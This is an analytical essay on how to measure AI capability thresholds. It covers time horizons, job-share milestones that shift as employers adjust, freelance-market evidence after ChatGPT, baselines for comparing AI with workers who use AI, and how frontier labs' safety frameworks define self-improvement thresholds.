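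When success falls this slowly with length, estimates of the horizon are also unstable. The spring version of the MIT study estimated that the leading models of early 2024 had a 50% horizon of about three hours. The success rates in the July version imply a horizon of roughly 20 hours for the same period, even though the overall share of usable answers was still 60%. Because of this instability, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

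The 50% standard is also far too low for most jobs. An employer would not keep a bookkeeper whose accounts were wrong every other month. In the MIT study, requiring 80% success instead of 60% cut the leading models' horizon from hours to no more than about five minutes throughout the period studied. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR also calls horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, but many jobs depend on projects that last for weeks.

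### The last part of the curve

When the list includes all jobs, physical work greatly increases the capability needed to reach a larger share. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga classed only 48.9% of US labour time as purely digital, so software without a body can't do much more than half of the list, however well it reasons. Going further requires robots that are dexterous, reliable and cheap enough to compete with people, and training language models with more compute won't be enough to produce them.

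Rare situations can mean that AI needs much more capability to perform a larger share of digital work as well. People who handle these situations well have often learned from years of experience, and AI may have few examples to train on. Rare situations matter most in work where a single mistake can do serious harm. Davidson contrasts driving, where a crash can't be undone, with drafting an email, where a bad draft can be rewritten.

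If the trend in the MIT study continued, raising the success rate from 90% to 99% would take about a third longer than raising it from 60% to 90%. Going from 99% to 99.9% would take nearly as long as going from 90% to 99%. Mertens and colleagues extrapolate to near-perfect success at the level of an average worker by 2035, but they caution that predictions near 100% depend heavily on the formula they chose.

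Trust is a different kind of obstacle because more capability may not remove it. A grieving family may want a person to conduct the funeral even if a machine could write a better eulogy. If "could perform" requires that customers accept the work, no amount of compute guarantees that AI will reach 100% of jobs. If the work only has to be good enough, trust affects adoption but not how much capability a given share of jobs requires.

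General systems might also make the last part short, because jobs that draw on the same skills would become automatable at about the same time. Davidson illustrates this with an economy built from 100 basic tasks, in which every job needs 90 of them. If AI learns the tasks one at a time, the share of whole jobs it can do stays at 0% until it has learned at least 90 tasks, then reaches 100% once it has learned all 100.

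Davidson adds that partly automating a job usually means reorganising the work around the machine, which can take decades. If AI improves much faster than firms can reorganise, there may be few jobs they can readily automate in part before AI can do them entirely. This would delay the 20% threshold and leave less time between it and 100%.

The MIT results partly support the argument for written work, since newer models improved by similar amounts in most groups of occupations. They give little reason to expect the same pace in physical work, because a model that gets better at writing maintenance schedules doesn't get better at making repairs. On a fixed list of all US jobs, the share of working time AI could perform might rise from 10% to 40% within a few years and then take much longer to reach 60%.

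## How the required capability rises as jobs adjust to AI

The list of jobs changes because employers rarely keep hiring people for work that a machine does well enough. If they stop paying people for the jobs AI can do, AI has to improve to be able to perform the same share of the jobs that remain.

### The moving-target argument

In an online discussion around the end of 2025 about what to call advanced AI, one writer proposed the drop-in remote worker as a milestone. The writer had previously set the threshold at AI that could do 50% of remote jobs, but thought even 10% would change a lot. They expected AI at that level to disrupt the economy severely and speed up AI research.

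Another participant replied that this milestone assumes remote jobs stay the same while AI improves. They argued that an AI system from late 2025 could have done many of the jobs posted in 2022 on the freelance platform Upwork, but that those jobs no longer appear because most people now try ChatGPT before paying a freelancer. The jobs still posted need abilities that a person can't get with a browser and $20. The first writer conceded that AI would have to be more capable to do 10% of today's jobs than to do 10% of 2022's jobs.

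The argument rests on three claims:

1. Recent AI could do many of the jobs people were hiring for in 2022.
2. Clients who can get the result from AI stop posting the job.
3. The jobs that remain, or that replace the old ones, are harder for AI.

The first claim is probably true of short written work but doubtful for Upwork as a whole. The best AI agent of October 2025 completed only 2.5% of the Upwork-style projects in the Remote Labor Index. Many of those projects are long design or video jobs, though, and a client who wanted a 300-word product description in 2022 was much easier to satisfy.

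The second claim doesn't have to hold for every client. Some never think of trying a chatbot, some can't tell whether its answer is good, and others want a person they can hold responsible, so clients still post some jobs that AI could do. The threshold rises as long as these jobs disappear faster than the rest.

The third claim could fail if cheaper work led people to order much more of it. For example, a shop that gets advertising copy for almost nothing may want ten times as much. But if a chatbot writes the extra copy, the added demand creates no new jobs for writers, and the list of current jobs still loses some of its easiest ones.

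The same difficulty affects any threshold that depends on an opportunity AI can use up. Another participant in the discussion had suggested the milestone of an AI that anyone could tell to go and make money. If thousands of people gave their AI that instruction, the easy profits would soon disappear. A later, more capable system might then fail the test because of competition.

A threshold used as a warning might never be reached. AI could acquire abilities that worry people without employers being able, at any point, to use it for everything they would hire a person to do.

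### Reaching 10% seven times

Suppose AI learns to do 10% of current jobs, all of those jobs vanish, and the workers move into the remaining kinds of job in their existing proportions. AI then learns to do 10% of what is left, and the same thing happens again. Starting from 100 kinds of job of equal size:

| Round | Jobs AI learns to do | Original jobs AI can do | Original jobs left |
|---|---|---|---|
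| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 19.0 | 81.0 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 27.1 | 72.9 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 34.4 | 65.6 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 41.0 | 59.0 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 46.9 | 53.1 |
| 7 | 5.3 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

In each round, AI can do 10% of current jobs. Someone who heard only that would think AI had made no progress, although it can now do more than half of the jobs on the original list. If Davidson's central guess applied to this list and the difficulty were spread evenly, going from 10% to 52% would take about 130 times as much effective compute.

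A short formula gives the size of the shift. Let d be the fraction of original jobs that have disappeared, all of them jobs AI can do, and let θ be the threshold as a share of the jobs that remain:

required share of original jobs = d + θ × (1 − d)

After the first round d is 0.1, so reaching 10% again requires AI that can do 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 19%, of the original jobs. If half of the original jobs have gone, a 10% threshold requires AI that can do 55% of them, a 50% threshold requires 75%, and a 90% threshold requires 95%. The required capability therefore rises most for low thresholds, and for a 100% threshold it doesn't rise unless new kinds of work appear.

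### A simple model of capability and adjustment

In the stepwise example, AI improves, then everyone adjusts, then AI improves again. In a real economy, both happen at once, and the current share depends on which is faster. The model below illustrates this with invented rates, and is not a published result or a forecast.

Let s be the share of current jobs AI could do. Let g be the yearly rate at which AI masters the jobs it can't yet do, and a the yearly rate at which the jobs it can do dissolve. Workers who lose those jobs move into the remaining mix, including some jobs that AI can also do. Two things then change s:

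- AI's progress adds g × (1 − s), because only jobs it can't yet do are left to master.
- Dissolving jobs removes a × s, but a fraction s of the displaced workers land in other jobs AI can do, so the net loss is a × s × (1 − s).

Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the rate of change:

ds/dt = (1 − s)(g − a × s)

If AI can perform none of the jobs at the start, the share of the base-year list it can perform after t years is 1 − e^(−g × t), whatever employers do. The table uses g = 0.2, which means AI becomes able to perform about 18% of the remaining jobs each year.

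| Years | Share of base-year jobs | Share of current jobs, a = 0.1 | Share of current jobs, a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 17% | 13% |
| 2 | 33% | 31% | 19% |
| 5 | 63% | 56% | 24% |
| 10 | 86% | 77% | 25% |

When a is 0.1, a job lasts ten years on average after AI becomes able to do it. The two shares stay fairly close, and AI can do more than half of current jobs after about four years. When a is 0.8, such a job lasts 15 months on average, and the current share settles at g ÷ a, or 25%. Each year, AI then becomes able to do another 15% of current jobs, while 20% of current jobs dissolve and a quarter of those workers take other jobs AI can do. These gains and losses cancel, so the share stays at 25% even though the AI keeps improving.

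A threshold stays out of reach for good if it is at or above g ÷ a. With g at 0.2, AI never reaches 50% of current jobs if they last 2.5 years or less on average once AI can do them. It never reaches 10% if they last six months or less. The next table shows how much of the original list AI can do when it first reaches each threshold:

| Average time a job lasts once AI can do it | At 10% of current jobs | At 50% of current jobs |
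|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% of original jobs | 56% of original jobs |
| 15 months | 13% | Never reached |
| 6.3 months | 29% | Never reached |

The 10% threshold barely rises in the first two rows because AI reaches it before many jobs have disappeared. It rises a lot only where jobs adjust very quickly, as they might when a client can test a chatbot in five minutes.

New kinds of work change the result. If every displaced worker moves into a new job that is beyond AI at first, the equation becomes:

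ds/dt = g × (1 − s) − a × s

The current share then settles at g ÷ (g + a). When a is 0.8, the share is 20%, compared with 25% in the first version. When a is 0.1, it is 67%, whereas in the first version AI could eventually do every current job. New work therefore lowers the share more when employers adjust slowly.

The model is heavily simplified. It keeps g constant, although the last jobs on the list may be much harder for AI, especially physical ones. It gives every job the same a, although some customers will keep paying for a person whatever AI can do. It has no unemployment, partly automated jobs or wages, so the whole workforce can move into an ever smaller set of occupations, with no account of who would pay them all. It also leaves out the possibility that firms' spending on AI speeds up AI research.

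Nobody has measured either rate for the whole economy. The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of g for one kind of work because its projects stay the same. The best score rose from 2.5% to 21.25% in about a year, so AI could now do about 19% of the projects it had previously failed. This is only weak support for the assumed 18%, because some of the gain came from better set-up and one year is a short record.

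### Freelance postings after ChatGPT

Freelance platforms are the best place to look for a, because clients hire for short projects and can stop at any time. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes them as markets with high turnover and little regulation, which makes them unusually responsive to new technology. Several teams of economists treated ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a natural experiment and compared work that AI could plausibly do with work it could not.

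*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Demirci and colleagues (2025) found a 21% fall in postings for automatable writing and coding jobs compared with more manual work. Postings for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. The review breaks the falls down by type of work: 30% for writing, 21% for software and web development, and 10% for engineering.

Suppose AI could do all the missing writing jobs. By the formula above, AI would then need to be able to do 37% of the old writing jobs to reach 10% of the remaining ones. This is an upper estimate, since some clients may have expected too much of ChatGPT and dropped jobs it did badly.

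*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* also summarises work by Teutloff and colleagues, who found the sharpest falls in short-term writing and translation jobs. This fits the moving-target argument, which predicts that the shortest jobs will disappear fastest. In work that complements AI, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices.

*AI and Jobs* (2023), a study of weekly data from an online labour platform, found that the number of completed hires fell in markets where AI mainly displaced freelancers and rose in markets where it mainly made them more productive. A high exposure score alone therefore doesn't show that a job is about to leave the list.

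The model's assumption that displaced workers move smoothly into other jobs only partly fits these markets. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that in the affected parts of the market, the supply of freelancers fell less than demand, so each remaining job attracted more bids. Some freelancers left the platform, and some programmers used ChatGPT to take on kinds of programming they had not done before.

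### Whether the remaining jobs are harder

A fall in postings shows that the list is changing, but the required capability rises only if the remaining jobs are harder for AI. The review reports that these jobs tended to be more complex and better paid, though the rise in pay seems to have been small. The Hustle's *AI is coming for your online freelance jobs* describes it as minimal. The article reports no large change in the work itself, but it quotes Xinrong Zhu, one of the researchers, suggesting that AI was mainly taking shorter, simpler jobs.

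In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) converted Upwork freelancers' written profiles into numerical form and measured how well the profiles and hourly rates predicted which freelancers clients wanted. After ChatGPT's release, profiles became less important and price became more important in the categories most exposed to AI. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the remaining jobs required rarer skills, because clients would then give more weight to freelancers' backgrounds.

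One explanation is that clients expect any freelancer to use AI and so worry less about experience. Another is that many of the remaining jobs are not very hard, and clients have not yet given them to AI. The second explanation would weaken the moving-target argument, because AI could then do more of the current list than the argument implies. How complex a job is for a person is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. Summarizing a long legal document may be easier for AI than trimming a short video.

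The most detailed recent evidence comes from Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork. They sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's categories of work and compared them with clients' job posts. Content writing made up 14.5% of the conversations but only about 1.3% of job posts. Between early 2023 and early 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall.

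Chin and colleagues then calculated how heavily people used ChatGPT for each of 63 categories, relative to the category's share of Upwork posts in early 2023:

| Pattern by late 2025 | Categories |
|---|---|
| Heavy ChatGPT use and a smaller share of posts, or light use and a larger share | 43 |
| Light ChatGPT use and a smaller share of posts | 14 |
| Heavy ChatGPT use and a larger share of posts | 6 |

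So 68% of the categories fit the idea that people now do the work with ChatGPT instead of hiring for it. The early-2023 share appears in both calculations, which would tend to hide this pattern, because a category whose share happened to be unusually low then would show both heavier ChatGPT use and a larger later gain.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the data. Shares have to add up to 100%, so a category can gain share while its posts decline, as long as they decline more slowly than the rest. Chin and colleagues also couldn't match ChatGPT users to Upwork clients, so they never observed a client trying the chatbot and then deciding not to post. Web development lost the most share between early 2025 and early 2026, about two percentage points, although it made up less than 1% of the ChatGPT conversations. People may be building websites with specialised coding tools, whose use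 isn't included in this data. But mobile development, which is also mostly programming, gained the most share.

In the same study, fixed-price budgets for projects involving AI were about 52% higher than for other posts in the same category and month, while hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher. Freelancers hired for AI projects also worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Clients seem to be buying bigger projects at nearly the same hourly price.

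These projects also combine tasks in less familiar ways. Pairs of tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI made up 8.4% of the pairs in AI-related posts, compared with 2.4% in other posts. In 98.6% of the rare pairs, both tasks had been common separately. For example, a client might now want one person to generate a video with AI, edit it and add motion graphics.

This matters for a job-share threshold because AI might be able to do each task separately and still fail at the combined project. A score based on separate tasks would then stay the same while the share of whole projects AI could do fell. But Chin and colleagues didn't test AI on the combined projects, so the evidence that these are harder for AI is indirect. Both companies also have a stake in the findings, since one sells AI and the other earns money when clients keep hiring freelancers.

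### Firms that stopped paying freelancers

Spending records show what clients buy rather than what they ask for in postings. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used records from Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for businesses. He followed firms that had paid freelancers through platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022.

| Share of the firms' total spending | Late 2021 | Third quarter of 2025 |
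|---|---|---|
| Freelance platforms | 0.66% | 0.14% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0% | 2.85% |

More than half of the firms that used these platforms in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. An update, Ramp's *What the jobs report won't show* (2026), put the figure at 58.5% by the first quarter of 2026, up eight percentage points from the second quarter of 2025.

The share of firms still using freelancers fell from 100% to 49.5% in three years, then to 41.5% in nine months. In both periods, an average of about 21% of the remaining firms stopped each year, so these figures don't show the acceleration Ramp describes. The rate could, however, have varied within the three years.

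Many of these firms would have stopped using freelancers even without AI. A company that needed a new logo in 2022 might have hired a designer for two quarters and then had no more work for one. Choosing firms because they were using freelancers at one moment almost guarantees that fewer of them will be doing so later.

To separate AI's effect from this background, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had relied on them less, reasoning that the heavy users had the most to gain from AI. By the third quarter of 2025, the heavy users' spending on freelance platforms had fallen by 15 percentage points more than that of the lightest users, and their spending on AI had risen by 0.8 points more. He estimates that each $1 they cut from freelance spending came with $0.03 more spending on AI, though dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, so the exact figure is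 uncertain. For firms with moderately heavy use, his estimate was $0.30.

This doesn't show that AI did a dollar's worth of freelance work for three cents, because firms may have given some of the work to their own employees or dropped it altogether. Stevens notes that he can't see the cost of extra engineers or computing, and he counted only AI bought from OpenAI and Anthropic, not from Google or Microsoft. Spending by the heaviest users was also unusually high in late 2021, before ChatGPT, so the two groups may already have been on different trends.

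The spending data are consistent with the claim that clients stop hiring for work they can give to AI. But we can't use them to estimate the value of a, because a firm that stops using freelancers drops the jobs AI can't do along with the ones it can.

### If AI improves faster than employers adjust

The moving-target argument is much weaker if AI goes from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything before organisations have time to react. The participant who raised the problem acknowledged this, and called the fixed milestone a fine assumption for anyone who expects progress that fast.

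The model gives the same answer. If g is 2, so that AI masters about 86% of the remaining jobs each year, and a stays at 0.1, AI can do about 91% of the original list by the time it can do 90% of current jobs. A forecaster who expects this has little reason to care which year's jobs a threshold uses, because AI will meet it on both lists within months.

The first writer conceded that AI needs more capability to perform 10% of today's jobs than 10% of 2022's, but also expected AI to advance faster than established organisations adapt. These views are in some tension, because the faster AI pulls ahead of organisations, the less the list of jobs changes and the less extra capability AI needs. Both can be right if adaptation is slow overall but quick for some kinds of work.

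That is roughly what one would expect from how people are hired. A client can quickly decide not to post a freelance job, while an employer with permanent staff has contracts, budgets and habits that take much longer to change. If a were 0.8 for freelance work and 0.1 for permanent jobs, the same AI could do 24% of current freelance jobs and 56% of current permanent jobs after five years, although it could do 63% of both original lists. The threshold should move most in freelance work, where this evidence comes from, so it would be unwise to assume the same shift for all remote jobs.

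Researchers could find out which case applies by testing each new AI system on two sets of jobs, one saved from a past year and one collected recently in the same way. If scores on the two sets rise together, employers are adjusting jobs slowly and the shifting threshold is a minor problem. If scores rise on the old set but stay flat on the new one, jobs are adjusting about as fast as AI improves. The graders would have to apply the same standard to both sets, and the new set would have to include permanent jobs as well as freelance ones.

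Knowing how long people keep hiring for a kind of work after AI becomes able to do it would also help. Freelance writing jobs fell soon after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests a short delay for work that a client can hand over without reorganising anything. If companies were still paying millions of employees for work that AI had been able to do reliably for years, that would suggest a long delay.

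A commenter on *The Problem*, an online essay about the risk of AI takeover, argued that if AI roughly matches people at all remote jobs for several years before vastly surpassing them, the later systems will arrive in a very different world that already has human-level AI. A threshold in the middle of the range would be most useful if that transition is slow, but a slow transition also gives a list of current jobs the most time to change.

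## When the workers used for comparison also use AI

A job-share threshold could move even if the list of jobs never changed, because it usually compares AI with human workers, and human workers now use AI. For example, drafting contracts as well as a lawyer is harder for an AI system if the lawyer also uses a good AI system.

### Three comparisons

The worker in the comparison can be any of these:

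- An unaided human works without AI.
- A human with today's tools uses whatever AI people in the job normally use at the time of the test.
- A human with the tools of a named year uses what people had then, such as the AI of 2024, even if the test takes place in 2030.

Suppose an accountancy firm runs a test on 100 tax returns that each contain one mistake. An AI system working alone finds 88 of the mistakes, and an accountant working without AI finds 80. When the accountant uses the AI, she finds 93, because knowing the clients helps her catch five of the 12 mistakes the AI misses. A year later, the firm repeats the test with equally difficult returns and a better AI system.

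| Who checks the returns | Mistakes found, first year | Mistakes found, second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88 | 95 |
| Accountant without AI | 80 | 80 |
| Accountant with current AI | 93 | 97 |
| Accountant with the first year's AI | 93 | 93 |

In both years, the AI beats the unaided accountant and loses to the accountant who uses that year's AI, even though the number of mistakes it misses falls from 12 to five. Compared with an accountant who uses the first year's AI, it fails in the first year and passes in the second.

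It is especially hard for an AI to match workers using today's tools when those tools include the same AI. An accountant, for example, can hand in the AI's answers unchanged, so she should rarely do worse than the AI alone, though she could if she overruled it when it was right. The AI can match her only if she adds nothing. This comparison therefore measures whether the person is still useful. The tests proposed by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra also measure this, by removing the humans.

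The cost comparison changes in the same way. If the accountant charges $100 an hour and a job takes her four hours alone or one hour with AI, an automated service that costs $150 is cheaper than the accountant working alone ($400) but more expensive than the accountant using AI ($100).

An employer deciding whether to replace staff should compare AI with workers using today's tools, since its staff have them. A forecaster needs to name the year of the workers' tools, for the same reason that forecasters need base-year jobs. Zhang and colleagues did this by specifying the worker of 2019. An "unaided human" standard doesn't specify whether the worker may use a spell-checker, or a search engine that puts an AI summary above its results. In practice, an unaided human is usually a human with the tools of some earlier year, so it is clearer to name the year.

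### OpenAI's 2024 baseline

The choice matters for AI companies' safety policies, which tie precautions to capability thresholds. Several of these thresholds concern AI that can do the companies' own research, because such AI could help build its successors faster than people can check them. These thresholds compare AI with AI researchers, who are probably among the heaviest users of AI.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". OpenAI must then meet a higher security standard.

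Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. The model must either be a superhuman research scientist or produce a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace that can be sustained for several months. The framework gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

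Using 2024 as a fixed baseline prevents a series of small gains from going unnoticed. Suppose each year's models make researchers 30% more productive than the previous year's models did. Year-to-year comparisons would always show a modest gain, but after three years researchers would be about 2.2 times (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3) as productive as they were in 2024.

OpenAI's researchers already had GPT-4 in 2024, and better models by the end of the year than at the start, so the 2024 baseline already includes help from AI, and that help improved during the year. It is also unclear whether the 2024 date applies to the imagined assistant as well as to the researchers. A mid-career engineer with the tools of 2026 would be a much more useful assistant than one with the tools of 2024, and so harder for a model to match.

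*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a LessWrong essay, argues that nobody could measure the Critical threshold, because OpenAI has not defined "generational improvement" or specified how long "several months" is. It proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has reached two months. The criticism is fair, but the proposed replacement can't be measured yet either. METR calls its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours, and two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, more than 20 times as long.

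The framework's threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses an earlier baseline. It compares the help a model gives a novice with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. A tester can come close to recreating this baseline by keeping chatbots away from the novices. The 2024 baseline for researchers is harder to recreate, because a tester would have to give them the chatbots available that year.

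### How OpenAI tests for the High level

OpenAI can't observe its 2024 researchers directly, so it uses tests as indirect evidence. One test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), contains 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to fixing 32 of the 41 bugs. This is below the score OpenAI treats as an indication of High capability.

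The time researchers originally spent on each bug can't change as their tools improve. But fixing bugs is only part of a research assistant's job, and OpenAI presents the test as a possible early sign of research ability, not a direct measure of the threshold.

In another test, a model has to reduce the time it takes to train a small language model on a single chip. The score is the percentage reduction in training time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast as the starting version. OpenAI calls this the "current" best human solution. If people use AI to improve on it, the best human score will partly reflect AI's help.

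OpenAI has also replaced older tests, partly because models were close to the top score on one and another contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. Both are good reasons, but a score on a new test can't show how much models have improved since the old one.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the record of revisions

Anthropic has used two comparisons for AI research, an entry-level remote researcher and a doubling of the pace of progress. According to its published list of policy changes, it split its AI research threshold into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

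The definition of the lower level doesn't include a year. A company that hired a beginner in 2024 to run routine experiments and repair code might now give that work to AI and hire beginners to supervise the AI. AI would have to be more capable to automate the new entry-level job than the old one, because the tasks are different and the person doing them has better tools.

Anthropic's policy did use a dated baseline for the higher level, which it defined as one year's growth in effective compute equal to two years of growth at the average pace between early 2018 and early 2024. Like OpenAI's 2024 baseline, this catches a series of small gains that a comparison with the previous year would miss. Someone still has to work out how much of the growth is due to AI, because effective compute also grows when companies spend more on training.

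Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. Such a definition may not require a comparison with humans. For example, whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus doesn't depend on how productive Google's researchers are.

A comparison is also needed when the danger is the speed of AI development. Google DeepMind (2025) recommends especially high security for machine-learning research because future models could "significantly accelerate and/or automate AI development itself". Anyone assessing this has to choose an earlier pace against which to judge acceleration, and decide which work counts as AI development in order to judge automation.

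If the worry is that AI will improve faster than people can oversee it, comparing research speed with a fixed baseline is not enough, because overseers also get better tools. Research at five times the 2024 pace would be less dangerous if safety checks had also become five times as fast, and research at twice the 2024 pace could be dangerous if the checks had not sped up at all. OpenAI set its Critical level because its current oversight practices might not keep up, so it would need to measure the speed of oversight as well as research.

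All three companies have revised their policies since setting these thresholds:

| Company | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Made self-improvement a separate category, after previously including it in "Model Autonomy" |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Announced that it was rewriting the framework |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold into two levels |
| Anthropic | February and April 2026 | Put versions 3.0 and 3.1 into effect |
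| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Recommended especially high security for its AI research thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Added "tracked capability levels" in some areas and merged AI research with misalignment |

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the August announcement came after OpenAI found that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. Revising a threshold as models get close to it can be reasonable, because the company learns a lot about the threshold at that stage, but that is also when the company has the most to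 gain from loosening it. Outsiders can tell a reasonable revision from a self-serving one only if the company also publishes how its models score under the old wording.

The company usually makes that judgement itself. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, describes the framework's April 2026 version as an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

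### METR's trials with software developers

Measuring how much AI speeds people up requires some of them to work without it. METR has run two trials of this kind with experienced open-source developers. In both, developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers recorded how long each task took.

| | First trial | Second trial |
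|---|---|---|
| Period | February to June 2025 | From August 2025 |
| Developers | 16 | 57, including 10 from the first trial |
| Pay | $150 an hour | $50 an hour |
| Change in time with AI | 19% longer | 18% shorter for returning developers, 4% shorter for new ones |
| 95% confidence interval | 2% to 39% longer | Returning: 38% shorter to 9% longer. New: 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The first result surprised almost everyone, including the developers, who had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. The trial had few developers, as Fortune reported, but it showed how wrong people can be about their own productivity.

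The second trial covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Its estimates point to a speed-up, but both confidence intervals include no effect. In its February update, METR (2026) called the data an unreliable signal, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI.

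One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without. A simple example shows how much this could distort the result. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks that take 10 hours each without AI and nine hours with it, plus two of these extreme tasks:

all ten tasks: 120 hours without AI, 76 hours with AI, a saving of 37%

eight ordinary tasks: 80 hours without AI, 72 hours with AI, a saving of 10%

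If the developer submits only the ordinary tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10% when the true saving is 37%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers. It also notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the error.

Other problems arose after the tasks had entered the trial. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. Some also wrote more documentation or tests under one condition than under the other, a difference that a trial measuring only time would not detect.

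The change from 19% longer to 18% shorter is not a good measure of how much AI improved in those months. The second figure comes from only ten returning developers, and METR had cut the pay by two thirds, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. METR still believes that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, based partly on what developers said in interviews. The interviews are weak evidence for the size of the change, because developers judged their own speed so badly in the first trial, but their reluctance to give up AI even for pay is harder to dismiss.

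### Anthropic's share of work and its pace

In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its Claude models "lead" 26% of the company's AI research and development. But in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, it found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

Both can be true. Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of the work and does it k times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at their old speed. If the work happens one step after another, the whole project speeds up by:

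speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ k)

With f at 26%, even an AI that finished its part instantly would make research only 1.35 times as fast. An AI three times as fast as people would make it 1.21 times as fast. To double the pace, the instant AI would have to do half of the work, and the slower one three quarters.

The formula is only a rough guide, because research tasks don't all happen one after another. If everyone is waiting for an experiment to finish on scarce computer chips, doing the other work faster may not save any time. People who hand work to AI can also start something else.

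AI might also lead projects that nobody would have done otherwise. If a company completes its usual 100 projects and AI adds 35 minor ones, AI leads 35 of the 135 projects, or 26%, while the original 100 take as long as before. Conversely, if people led every project and AI halved the time each took, AI's share would be 0% but work would go twice as fast.

Both statements are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. Anthropic benefits if customers and investors believe that Claude can do advanced research, but a finding that AI had doubled the pace could bring demands for stricter safeguards. These incentives favour a high share and a low speed-up, which is the combination Anthropic reported. This is a good reason to want outsiders to check both numbers, though it doesn't show that either is wrong.

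The speed-up is much harder to check than the share. An outsider with access to project records could review who or what led each project. To attribute a faster pace to AI, they would have to estimate how fast the same researchers would have worked without it, with the same number of chips and colleagues.

### When nobody works the old way

By 2030, there may be no AI researchers who still work the way researchers did in 2024. One could argue that a baseline frozen at 2024 would then be useless, because nobody could observe the people it describes. A company could claim that its researchers were only 1.8 times as productive as in 2024, and no experiment could disprove the claim.

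The simplest solution is to use archived measurements of human work. OpenAI's 41 bugs come with a record of roughly how long people took to fix them, so nobody has to fix them again by hand. The products that human experts made for GDPval could serve the same purpose. But the time recorded for the bugs, "hours to days", is too vague to reveal a 30% speed-up, and an archive contains only the tasks that someone saved. A later model may also have learned the answers during training. Archives therefore work better for testing whether AI can do particular tasks than for measuring the pace of a whole research programme.

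Researchers could also keep a group of people working without AI, or with old AI. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which should make people more willing to follow the rules. It could set the tasks itself, so that developers can't hold back the ones where AI helps most. It could also assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none, but METR warns that this design would make it even harder to recruit typical developers and would be less likely to detect a real effect.

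People who agree to work without AI for months are probably unusual, and those who used to rely on it may be out of practice. If a developer working without AI now takes 12 hours on a task that took 10 in 2022, the comparison will exaggerate AI's benefit. Comparison groups working without AI are most convincing when the period is short and the people in them have recently done similar work without it.

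Researchers can also reconstruct the old baseline from other evidence. METR plans to use questionnaires, time-use studies and records of how developers use AI. It notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes about 4% of the code changes saved on the code-hosting site GitHub, but this figure measures a share of work and is weak evidence of speed.

A more direct reconstruction links a series of short comparisons. Researchers might find that people work 1.4 times as fast with 2025 tools as with 2024 tools, and 1.3 times as fast with 2026 tools as with 2025 tools. Multiplying the two gives a speed-up of 1.82 since 2024. Chaining comparisons works here, as it does for price indices. It is also easier for participants, who only have to go back to last year's tools.

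Errors in the links multiply along with the estimates. If each link could be 15% too high or too low, the true speed-up could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.4, a range too wide to show whether the pace had doubled. The method also requires access to the older models, so a company that plans to use a 2024 baseline in 2030 has to keep those models available or measure each link before it retires them.

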